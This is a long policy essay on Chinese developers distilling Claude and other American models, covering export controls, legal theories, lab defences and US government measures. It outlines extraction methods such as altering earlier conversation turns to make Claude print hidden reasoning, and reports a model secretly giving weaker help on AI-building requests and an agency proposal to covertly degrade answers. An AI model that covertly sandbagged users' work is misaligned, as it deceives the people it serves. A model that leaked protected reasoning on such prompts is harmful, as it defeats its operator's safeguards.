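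The evidence of military use is fairly good. *2028* reports that China's army has bought systems that use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. CNAS adds that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system powered by DeepSeek.

Neither example depends on missing safeguards, because an army can ask a domestic supplier for a version that does what it wants. An army doesn't need distilled models either. In 2024, researchers including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science described a military tool they had built on Meta's openly available Llama. Distillation would help the army mainly by giving it a more capable model than Chinese developers could otherwise supply.

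### The export-control argument

Anthropic's second argument concerns chips, and also has three premises:

1. Distillation lets Chinese developers narrow a lead that export controls are meant to protect.
2. People who do not know about the distillation see the progress and conclude that the controls have failed.
3. Distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips.

Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, explained why the company emphasizes them: "we think hardware is our advantage for the next several years." *2028* cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

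Chhabra quantified the first premise at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2026. He said the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in frontier models and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

The first figure agrees with other estimates. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* puts the American lead at roughly seven months and suggests it may be growing. DeepSeek admitted to being three to six months behind.

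Chhabra's second figure is much harder to check. It implies that distillation has halved the American lead, which is close to the upper end of what Epoch AI's rough guess about efficiency would support. According to Seth's report, Chhabra gave no calculation for it, so it is a judgement by a company with a stake in the answer.

He also said that "virtually all of China's leading labs" were distilling American models, which goes further than Anthropic's public accusations, and that each week Anthropic was closing millions of accounts that facilitated distillation. The largest campaign Anthropic had described by then used about 25,000 accounts over six weeks. The two figures are compatible if resellers open huge numbers of accounts and Anthropic closes most of them before they are used much, but Anthropic has not explained the difference.

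### Whether controls have failed

The second premise is partly right. If a Chinese model performs well partly because it was distilled from Claude, its performance is weaker evidence that Chinese engineers have found methods that make up for a lack of advanced chips.

Export controls are meant to preserve a lead in AI, and they leave a gap if they stop a country from buying chips but not what the chips produce. Critics can reasonably cite distillation as evidence against the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI this way. Their argument looks stronger the easier it is to copy a model through its answers.

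*2028* attributes China's progress to talent, smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres as well as distillation. This is probably true, but with so many explanations available, it is hard to say what would count against the controls. Supporters can say the controls are working if China falls behind, and that someone evaded them if it catches up. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how large a lead they expect once the loopholes close. Anthropic came close to doing so in May, when it wrote that action on both chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

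### Does distillation need chips?

The third premise is in tension with the first. In the same February post, Anthropic wrote that distillation delivers powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development. The more time and money distillation saves, the less the chips should matter. Although CNAS supports action against distillation, it points out that Chinese developers can save their own scarce computing power for other uses because American machines generate the data.

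Collecting answers requires hardly any chips, since Anthropic's servers generate the answers. Training a model to imitate them does not require very many either. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Training DeepSeek's V3 once on all of Alibaba's exchanges would take only about a tenth of the computing power used to pretrain it, even on the higher estimate of the exchanges' length, and less if Alibaba kept only the best answers.

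The best reply is that distillation makes computing power more productive instead of replacing it. *2028* makes this point about better algorithms, and it may apply to distillation too. DeepSeek trained four student models on the same R1 examples, and the largest, which had taken far more computing power to pretrain, did much better than the smallest. So a developer with more chips can gain more from the same examples.

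Suppose American developers have 11 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, the advantage *2028* projects if Washington tightens its controls. If distillation makes each Chinese chip do the work of three, the effective advantage falls to about 3.7 to 1. If Washington instead relaxed the controls and the raw advantage fell to 4 to 1 (an invented figure), distillation would reduce it to about 1.3 to 1. On these assumptions, distillation makes every additional chip more valuable to China, and chip controls and action against distillation reinforce each other.

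After the imitation is over, a distiller still needs chips to improve its student through reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own attempts, and to run it for customers. Both uses involve generating text. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic singled out Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China, because it is good at generating text even though it is worse than the leading chips for initial training. The US government blocked the chip's sale to China that April and reversed the decision in July.

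This reply works only if distillation is moderately powerful. If distillation had no effect, it could not explain China's progress. If it could bring any developer close to the frontier for a small fixed cost, chip controls would mostly limit how many customers China could serve. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes efficiency several times higher, which would fall in the range where the reply works.

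The claim that distillation itself needs advanced chips is the weakest part of the argument. In May Anthropic wrote of a "minimum threshold of compute" for effective distillation but did not say what it was. Every developer it has accused must already be above that threshold. A newcomer can also skip the most expensive stage of training by downloading an open-weight base model. Tighter controls would probably make distillation less rewarding for China's leading labs, but there is little reason to think they would stop it.

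### Who has an interest in the answer

Anthropic would profit from winning this argument. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Anthropic had become the fourth-most valuable private company in the world, and it has since filed to go public. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) asked how well the company can defend its lead against Chinese competitors. Those competitors often charge much less or give their models away. Anthropic is also one of the world's largest buyers of computing power, so it may benefit when chips that would have gone to China stay on the American market.

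Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) makes this charge directly. It responds to a September essay in which Dario Amodei proposed measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Amodei has long argued that democracies should keep a lead in AI. The Chinese state, which owns Global Times, wants access to chips.

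Some American critics have commercial interests too. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts chip exports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Chinese open-weight models through their cloud services, although Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. Many American businesses save money by using Chinese models. Other critics have no obvious commercial interest. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that concentrating on keeping AI from bad actors gives a few Silicon Valley companies more power and distracts from strengthening computer defences.

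Anthropic's position means giving up legitimate sales in China, and investors learn from each public accusation that competitors can copy part of what it sells. Anthropic also supported chip controls before it complained about distillation, so it did not adopt that policy in response to Alibaba.

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, and Nvidia's income has no bearing on whether export controls work. Motive matters most when someone makes a claim without showing evidence, as Anthropic does with its unpublished experiment on dangerous capabilities and Chhabra did with his 18-month figure. It matters less for R1's 94 per cent figure, which CAISI measured itself. CAISI has an interest too, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the DeepSeek results to announce that "American AI dominates". But it also reported that GLM-5.2 refused most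 openly malicious hacking requests, which did not help the administration's case.

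## Whether unauthorised distillation is theft

Politicians often describe distillation as stealing. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Theft ordinarily means taking someone's property so that they no longer have it. When a developer trains on Claude's answers, Anthropic still has its model, and it has also been paid unless someone used a stolen card or login. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that "theft" is effective rhetoric but misdescribes distillation.

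The accusations against Chinese developers involve four acts:

1. Training a model on a rival's outputs.
2. Breaking the contract under which the rival sold them.
3. Getting access with false identities, or with stolen cards or login details.
4. Passing customers' data to a third party without telling them.

Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title calls the country's AI founders politically stupid, accuses Anthropic of setting an "agenda trap" by putting breach of contract, fraud and the forwarding of customers' requests under one name. Anyone who then argues about whether distillation is normal has accepted that the three are a single offence. Different laws apply to each, and a developer can do any one of them without the others. Anthropic had some reason to report them together, since it alleges that the same companies did all three, but each allegation needs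 its own proof.

### Training on a rival's answers

Copyright gives Anthropic little help. American copyright protects only what humans write, which excludes most of Claude's output. Anthropic's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer, as Variant's *License to Distill* points out. (Variant is an investment firm that backs challengers to the big labs and discloses its interest in the question.) Anthropic could argue instead that the answers derive from Claude's weights, but a distiller never sees the weights, and a training process, not an author, sets them. Philipp's *From Prompt to Clone* (2026) concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing US law.

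The most helpful precedent for a lab is Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence. ROSS trained a competing search tool on case summaries from the legal database Westlaw, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. But people had written those summaries, and the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

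Trade-secret law is more promising for the labs. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Taking one is unlawful only if the taker uses "improper means", which the federal statute defines to include bribery, misrepresentation and espionage. The statute expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to learn how it works, as when a carmaker buys a rival's car and takes it apart.

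*Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) explains how this rule applies to different parts of a product. Features that anyone can see are not secrets. Features that take real effort to work out are protected against theft but not against reverse engineering. Code that stays on a company's servers is fully protected in practice, because customers can study what it does but never receive it. Claude's weights are protected in the same way as that code, but anyone who has acquired access to Claude fairly may study its behaviour.

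A lab that sued would therefore have to say which secret the distiller took. The best precedent for the labs is Compulife v. Newman, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a website in four days. Each quote was public, but the court held that collecting so many by machine could be an improper way to acquire the database behind them. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation, although she knew of no published decision on the point. Sokhansanj thinks the case does not cover distillation.

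Sokhansanj has the better argument about ordinary answers. In Compulife, the bot copied part of an existing database, whereas Claude generates its answers on request, and even 151 million exchanges do not amount to a copy of Claude's weights. Using a false identity may make the means improper, but an answer that any customer could buy is still not a secret.

The argument that distillation is theft may be stronger when it captures hidden reasoning traces. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that the case would change if distillers could get complete reasoning that a lab had kept private, but that there was no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic reported that one developer had found ways to extract Claude's reasoning. If Anthropic can prove this and show that it took reasonable steps to hide the traces, it has a plausible trade-secret claim over them, though the claim would not cover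 the rest of the exchanges.

According to Mandel and colleagues, scholars have defended reverse engineering partly because it used to be slow and expensive, which gave inventors time to profit before competitors caught up. That defence is weaker if distillation is quick and cheap. This is a reason to consider changing the law, but it does not show that distillers have broken current law.

### Breaking the terms of service

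Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid reselling access without approval or getting round Anthropic's protective measures. Customers accept these terms by clicking a button, and American courts routinely enforce agreements made that way. A developer that agreed to the terms and then trained a rival model on Claude's answers has almost certainly broken them.

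It is less certain whether a court would enforce the promise. Under a doctrine called pre-emption, federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are in effect copyright claims. In 2024 a federal judge applied it against the social network X, which had sued a company called Bright Data for copying public posts. X did not own the posts, and the judge thought its terms of service would create a private copyright system. Anthropic likewise gives away the rights in Claude's answers but tries to control their use.

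Anthropic has a better case than X had against Bright Data, because Anthropic sells its models' answers to customers who agree to a price and conditions, whereas Bright Data copied pages that anyone could read. Variant also notes that most courts let contract claims survive pre-emption. Terms that forbid false account details or resale are even less likely to be pre-empted, since they govern conduct rather than copying.

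Anthropic has argued the opposite as a defendant. Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping the site in breach of Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument and sent the case back to a state court. The ruling settled only which court should hear the case, but its reasoning would help Anthropic against a distiller.

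*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) also objects that terms against competition may conflict with antitrust law. A distiller would have to show harm to competition as a whole, though, which is hard when several labs sell similar models. The paper's more serious objection is that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who finds Claude's answers online can use them without breaching it.

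Proving financial loss is another difficulty. The judge in X's case also found that X had not shown any harm from the access itself. Anthropic could claim the cost of detecting and investigating the accounts, but the larger loss it complains of, a stronger competitor, comes from the training rather than the access.

Even so, contract may be the most practical civil claim. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused a competitor of using false professional credentials to extract the hidden instructions behind OpenEvidence's product. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims, but its contract claim survived an attempt to have it dismissed.

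### False identities and stolen credentials

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that misusing permitted access was not a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, someone who opens an account honestly and trains a rival model on Claude's answers has probably breached a contract but not violated the Act.

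A lab has a stronger claim against someone it has already shut out. Courts in scraping cases have accepted that a person whose access to a password-protected service has been revoked may not return under another name. Anthropic's claim is strong if it can show that Alibaba was behind the accounts that took over after a ban, and that Alibaba knew it was no longer allowed to use the service. The case is clearer when someone uses stolen login details. In United States v. Cuomo, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' details on a state website to get protected records.

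A company that sues under the Act must also show at least $5,000 in losses. Anthropic could probably spend that much investigating a single campaign, but courts disagree about whether such costs count as losses.

The wire-fraud statute may fit the false accounts better. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying over electronic communications, and carries up to 20 years in prison. Paying for access would not by itself be a defence. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had won painting work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, and held that prosecutors did not have to prove he meant to leave the customer worse off.

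The lie also plainly mattered to Anthropic, which refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Prosecutors would have more trouble showing that the developer obtained "property". In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that depriving someone of information they need to make a business decision is not enough. A court would have to accept that Claude's answers, or the computing time used to produce them, count as property. Paying with stolen cards avoids this problem because it takes money from the cardholder or the bank. In either case, prosecutors would have to connect the developer to the lie, which is difficult when a proxy service opened the accounts.

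### Passing on customers' data

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* treats the alleged relaying of customers' requests to Claude as a case of distillation, as Anthropic does. But the relaying would wrong the customers even if nobody had trained a model on Claude's replies.

China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to tell people and get their separate consent before it gives their personal data to another organisation or sends it abroad. If Moonshot did what Anthropic alleges without telling its users, this may be the clearest breach of law in the affair. European data-protection law has comparable rules, and American consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices. However, the right to complain belongs mainly to the customers and regulators, not Anthropic. A vague clause about "service providers" in the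 user agreements might also give the companies a partial defence.

### Five cases

| What happens | Breach of the teacher's terms? | Deceptive access? | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab distils its own model | No | No | Lawful |
| A start-up fine-tunes a model on answers it paid for | If the model competes with the seller's | No | A contract claim at most |
| A researcher trains on published Claude transcripts | Probably not | No | Probably lawful |
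| A company buys logs from a reseller | By the reseller | Depends on how the reseller got them | Uncertain |
| A company uses thousands of false identities | Yes | Yes | Strong civil claims and possible crimes |

The start-up's position depends on whether its product competes with Claude. A general assistant does, but a model that sorts the company's own invoices does not obviously do so. Tishler describes a likely defence, that the company used the answers only to check its own model. Elon Musk made a similar point in court about xAI's use of OpenAI's models, calling it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Checking and training can both involve large numbers of similar questions, so a lab might need the start-up's internal records to tell them apart.

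The researcher has made no promise about transcripts that other people published, and Anthropic owns no copyright in them. The transcripts may still contain private information or long passages that a user wrote and owns.

Logs bought from a reseller are the hardest case. The buyer has no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic would have to show that the buyer acted together with the reseller. Trade-secret law can apply to someone who knew, or had reason to know, that another person had acquired a secret improperly, but only if the logs contain a secret. If the reseller copied its customers' conversations without telling them, those customers may have a better claim than Anthropic.

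The company that used false identities is in the most trouble, but its conduct is fraudulent because it lied about who it was, not because it trained a model. Using the same false identities to have Claude write advertisements would also have been fraudulent.

The choice of legal theory also matters to people who never distilled anything. Tishler asks what would happen to a start-up that builds on a free model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from a frontier model. If courts treated the distillation as trade secret theft, the start-up could be liable once it had reason to know about it, whereas a contract claim against the developer would not affect the start-up. Every business that uses Kimi K3 could face the same question, since American officials have publicly accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude's answers.

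### Why the labs have not sued

By early December 2026, no American lab had announced a lawsuit against a Chinese developer over distillation. Henderson and Lemley observed in 2024 that model developers had suspended accounts but had never gone to court to enforce their terms.

Neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and the specialist quoted by Caixin Global blamed this for the companies' preference for lobbying. The lack of a definition explains why a lab would avoid a test case about training, but not why labs have not sued over the accounts, since a court can decide whether someone lied on a registration form without defining distillation. The labs are not reluctant to sue in general. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reported in October that AI companies increasingly bring trade-secret cases against competitors and former employees. Such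 cases can fail. In June a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over former employees, without permission to amend it.

Variant's explanation is that Anthropic could win a judgment against a Chinese lab but rarely enforce it. This is convincing for DeepSeek, a private company based in China, but less so for Alibaba, which sells cloud services abroad and has shares listed in New York. A lawsuit would also expose Anthropic's evidence and give authors and websites arguments to use against Anthropic in their own cases. Sanctions create fewer of these problems for a lab like Anthropic. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions and notes that the government can base them on undisclosed records, including classified intelligence.

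### The July open letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July, first appeared with 25 signatories, including IBM, Palantir, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. Most of it defends open-weight models against "premature restrictions". The letter does not mention China, but it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

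In the one paragraph on distillation, the signatories ask policymakers not to "conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation", but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns".

Anthropic had made much the same distinction in February. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI. OpenAI could sign without withdrawing its complaints about DeepSeek, because the letter condemns unlawful extraction without defining it. The signatories would probably disagree about the definition. They could easily condemn the use of a false identity, but the letter does not say whether extraction is unlawful when a company pays under its own name and then trains a competing model in breach of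 its contract.

### The charge of hypocrisy

When Anthropic made its first accusations, critics replied that it had built Claude from other people's writing without asking them. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes one Reddit user who wrote, "How the turn tables." In July, Beijing in turn accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

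The critics' best evidence is a lawsuit by authors who accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The judge had already ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, so the settlement does not show that a lab has to pay authors before it trains on their work.

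Anthropic's defenders can argue that distilling Claude differs from training Claude in two ways. A Chinese coding model trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude for customers, whereas Claude does not replace the novels it learned from. The accused developers also allegedly had to lie to get their material, while much of Claude's training text was on public web pages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic made a related point on X, writing that distillation is legitimate when it follows the rules for licensed and open-source technology.

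The distinction about competition holds only in part, because a translator may lose work to Claude, and a forum may lose visitors when Claude answers questions that used to bring them there. The distinction about access is weaker, because Anthropic obtained pirated copies of books it could have bought. Reddit also alleges that Anthropic bypassed the site's technical safeguards and misrepresented its compliance with the site's rules.

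Anthropic's terms also weaken this defence, because they forbid even an honest, paying customer to train a competing model. The company therefore objects to more than deception. Anthropic can reply that its customers agreed to these terms, while most authors whose work it used had no such agreement with it. But Reddit did have a user agreement, and Anthropic argued that copyright law overrode Reddit's claim to enforce it.

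None of this excuses using false identities or stolen cards, which also harms people with no connection to AI. The charge of hypocrisy is more relevant to proposals for new rights. If Congress let labs control what others may learn from their models' answers, the labs would gain a protection they have opposed in court when writers and websites sought it against them.

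## What has been done against distillation

American labs have responded to distillation with technical measures rather than lawsuits. The US government has issued two memoranda and an advisory, and members of Congress have introduced several bills that have not passed. The government's strictest recent measure, a November rule on foreign data centres, restricts the supply of computing power rather than access to models' answers.

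### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic tries to find and ban whole groups of accounts that work for one organisation, rather than single accounts. In September, it reported that when its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, they can require the user to prove their identity. Anyone who fails to do so loses the account.

Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts behind them.

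Other defences make Claude's output less useful to a student model. Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace. The full trace still passes through the customer's software in encrypted form, because Claude needs it to continue a long task. Distillers found that they could sometimes get Claude to print the trace by altering earlier parts of the conversation. According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page for developers, the API guards against this by checking whether the earlier conversation has changed. If it has, the API returns an error or carries on without the trace. Anthropic first applied the check to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and now applies it to every account on its newest models.

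Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites "early evidence" that the new methods had cut harvested data by about 90 to 99 per cent. This estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the count would also fall if distillers became better at hiding.

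The remaining text could still be useful. If Alibaba's exchanges held 302 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, a cut of 90 to 99 per cent would leave 3 billion to 150 billion. For comparison, Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentages cover only reasoning, while the token estimate covers all the text.

Anthropic also published results on how much full reasoning traces help distillation. A student model trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The second student failed 44 per cent more tasks. Summarising made distillation less effective, but how much less depends on the student's score before distillation. If that score had been 60 per cent (an invented figure),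 the summaries would still have delivered more than half of the gain from full traces.

The same article reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic totalled trillions of tokens. It described this as a weakness in the whole industry's incentives, since defences cost money and distillers are paying customers.

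### The cost to honest customers

Anthropic says the error rate of its extraction classifier is below 0.1 per cent. If that means the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, a programmer whose automated tool sends 1,000 requests a day could lose up to one a day on average. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so honest customers sometimes pay for an answer they do not get.

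The check on earlier conversation also affects some ordinary software. Programs often insert reminders, change the tools available to Claude partway through a conversation, or shorten a long conversation to save money. Their developers have to rewrite these features or let Claude continue without its previous reasoning. Anthropic warns that losing this reasoning can significantly increase the amount of text Claude produces, which customers pay for.

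These drawbacks are at least visible. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised labs to go further and "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. The argument for secrecy is that a distiller who is blocked will try another route, while one who doesn't notice the alteration may train a model on spoiled data.

A small error rate can still harm many honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and a classifier catches all of those but also flags one in 1,000 honest requests. About half of the flagged requests would be honest. Under the agencies' advice, those customers could receive worse code or a wrong figure without knowing it. Distillers might suffer less, because the agencies report that the developers' software tests answers for tampering, which ordinary customers have little reason to do.

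A lab could reduce the harm by altering the style of an answer rather than its substance. A watermark, for example, would leave the answer correct. But the agencies want the alterations to spoil the student model's training, and a watermark would not do that.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic had already tried secret interference and apologised for it three months before the agencies gave their advice. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page document describing the model that Fable would give users less effective help with building frontier AI models, without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

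Researchers objected within hours. Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hampering others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

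Anthropic then stopped hiding the limit but kept it in place, though some reports said it had withdrawn the limit itself. Fable would now visibly pass such requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests about hacking and biology. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusal altogether.

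The hidden limit concerned people who wanted Claude's help to build AI, such as the engineers at Alibaba who allegedly had it write software for developing models. Fable had a separate safeguard against distillation, which told users when it switched models, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

Anthropic's explanation is still relevant to the agencies' advice. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Despite these advantages, Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". When a safeguard is visible, customers can find out about a mistake and complain or use another model.

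### Sharing between labs

A distiller that one lab blocks can go to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu did this when Fable's safeguards frustrated it. In October, Anthropic therefore urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences.

OpenAI was already doing some of the same work. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began by early July and manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing protected reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or access stored conversations. Anthropic was seeing similar attempts that month, so comparing records might have shown whether the same people were behind both.

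The natural place for such comparisons is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They have exchanged some information there, but uncertainty about competition law was limiting how much they shared, according to an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. Competitors who discuss which customers to refuse can appear to be colluding. The Just Security article argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of attack methods and signs of fraudulent accounts, but that cautious company lawyers will limit it until the government gives clearer guidance.

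In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent by announcing that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress wrote that protection into law the next year. The article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the two agencies for a similar statement about distillation. The agencies could issue it easily and without confronting Beijing. But it should cover only technical warnings, because AI labs also compete on price and would gain from jointly shutting out cheaper rivals.

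### What the executive branch has ordered

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum NSTM-4 | 23 April | Commits the administration to share information, develop best practices and "explore" penalties |
| Presidential memorandum | 5 June | Instructs agencies to form partnerships with AI companies |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June; lifted by 30 June | Restricted Anthropic's supply of the two models |
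| Joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | 8 September | Nothing; it recommends steps to AI companies |
| Commerce Department rule on chips | 19 November | Data centres need a licence to use advanced chips for significant Chinese computing |

Kratsios signed NSTM-4 for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It sets no penalty and requires nothing of American labs or Chinese developers. Uren mocked the administration for promising to explore measures rather than take them. The following day, however, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

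The joint advisory came four and a half months later and provided some of the promised information and best practices, all of them voluntary. Besides altering answers, it recommends that labs improve detection, for example by comparing how much customers use with what they pay for. It also recommends that labs, cloud platforms and resellers of several companies' models compare what they see, because developers who spread their requests over many suppliers are hard to recognise from any single supplier's records.

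The government's temporary controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did bind Anthropic. Fable became unavailable on 12 June, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented distillation of the two models, but only because they stopped practically everyone from using either one.

The November rule could affect what developers can do with the results of distillation, though it does not regulate distillation itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies as American-owned.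 Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they could not legally import.

### The Entity List and Beijing

The Commerce Department could also put the accused developers on its Entity List, which would require anyone sending them controlled American technology to get a licence. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

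In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not yet listed anyone over distillation. That apparently remained true at the start of December. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for such listings on 15 November. Five days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China recommended in a joint report imposing costs on developers for illicit extraction.

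Two of the accused companies, SenseTime and Zhipu, were already on the Commerce Department's Entity List for other reasons. The department added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over work that it said helped China's military. If Anthropic's account is right, both later trained models on Claude's answers. A listing makes chips and other American technology harder to buy, but Anthropic was already refusing to sell Claude to either company, so being listed gave them no new reason to stop. A listing might deter Alibaba more, since it has a large business abroad to protect.

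Relations with Beijing appear to have affected some measures more than others. Trump was due in Beijing three weeks after NSTM-4 appeared, and the administration shelved the listings the month after that trip. But it announced the data-centre rule in November, as he was heading to Asia again. A general rule may be easier to defend in talks than a blacklist of well-known Chinese companies, although a single exception is weak evidence for this.

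If the labs' technical defences succeed, the case for penalties could also weaken. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that such defences might reduce the need for the government to intervene.

### Congress

The main bill on distillation is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. It would work in stages:

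1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would assess which companies had extracted American models' capabilities and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. The government would publish the names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and report to Congress, with yearly updates for three years.
3. A committee of officials would vote on adding those companies and their majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List.
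4. The president could freeze their property in the United States and ban transactions with them.

The bill would also create a confidential channel for labs to report to the government, but reporting would be voluntary. The president could decide whether to use the bill's strongest measure, freezing property. Just Security defends this discretion because an administration can bargain with a penalty it is free to withhold. But the administration could also do nothing, as it did with the listings in June.

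The assessment may be the most useful part, because it would require the government to examine how much each developer's models depend on distillation. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that this is not publicly known. It also warns that blocking sanctions on those developers could affect American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

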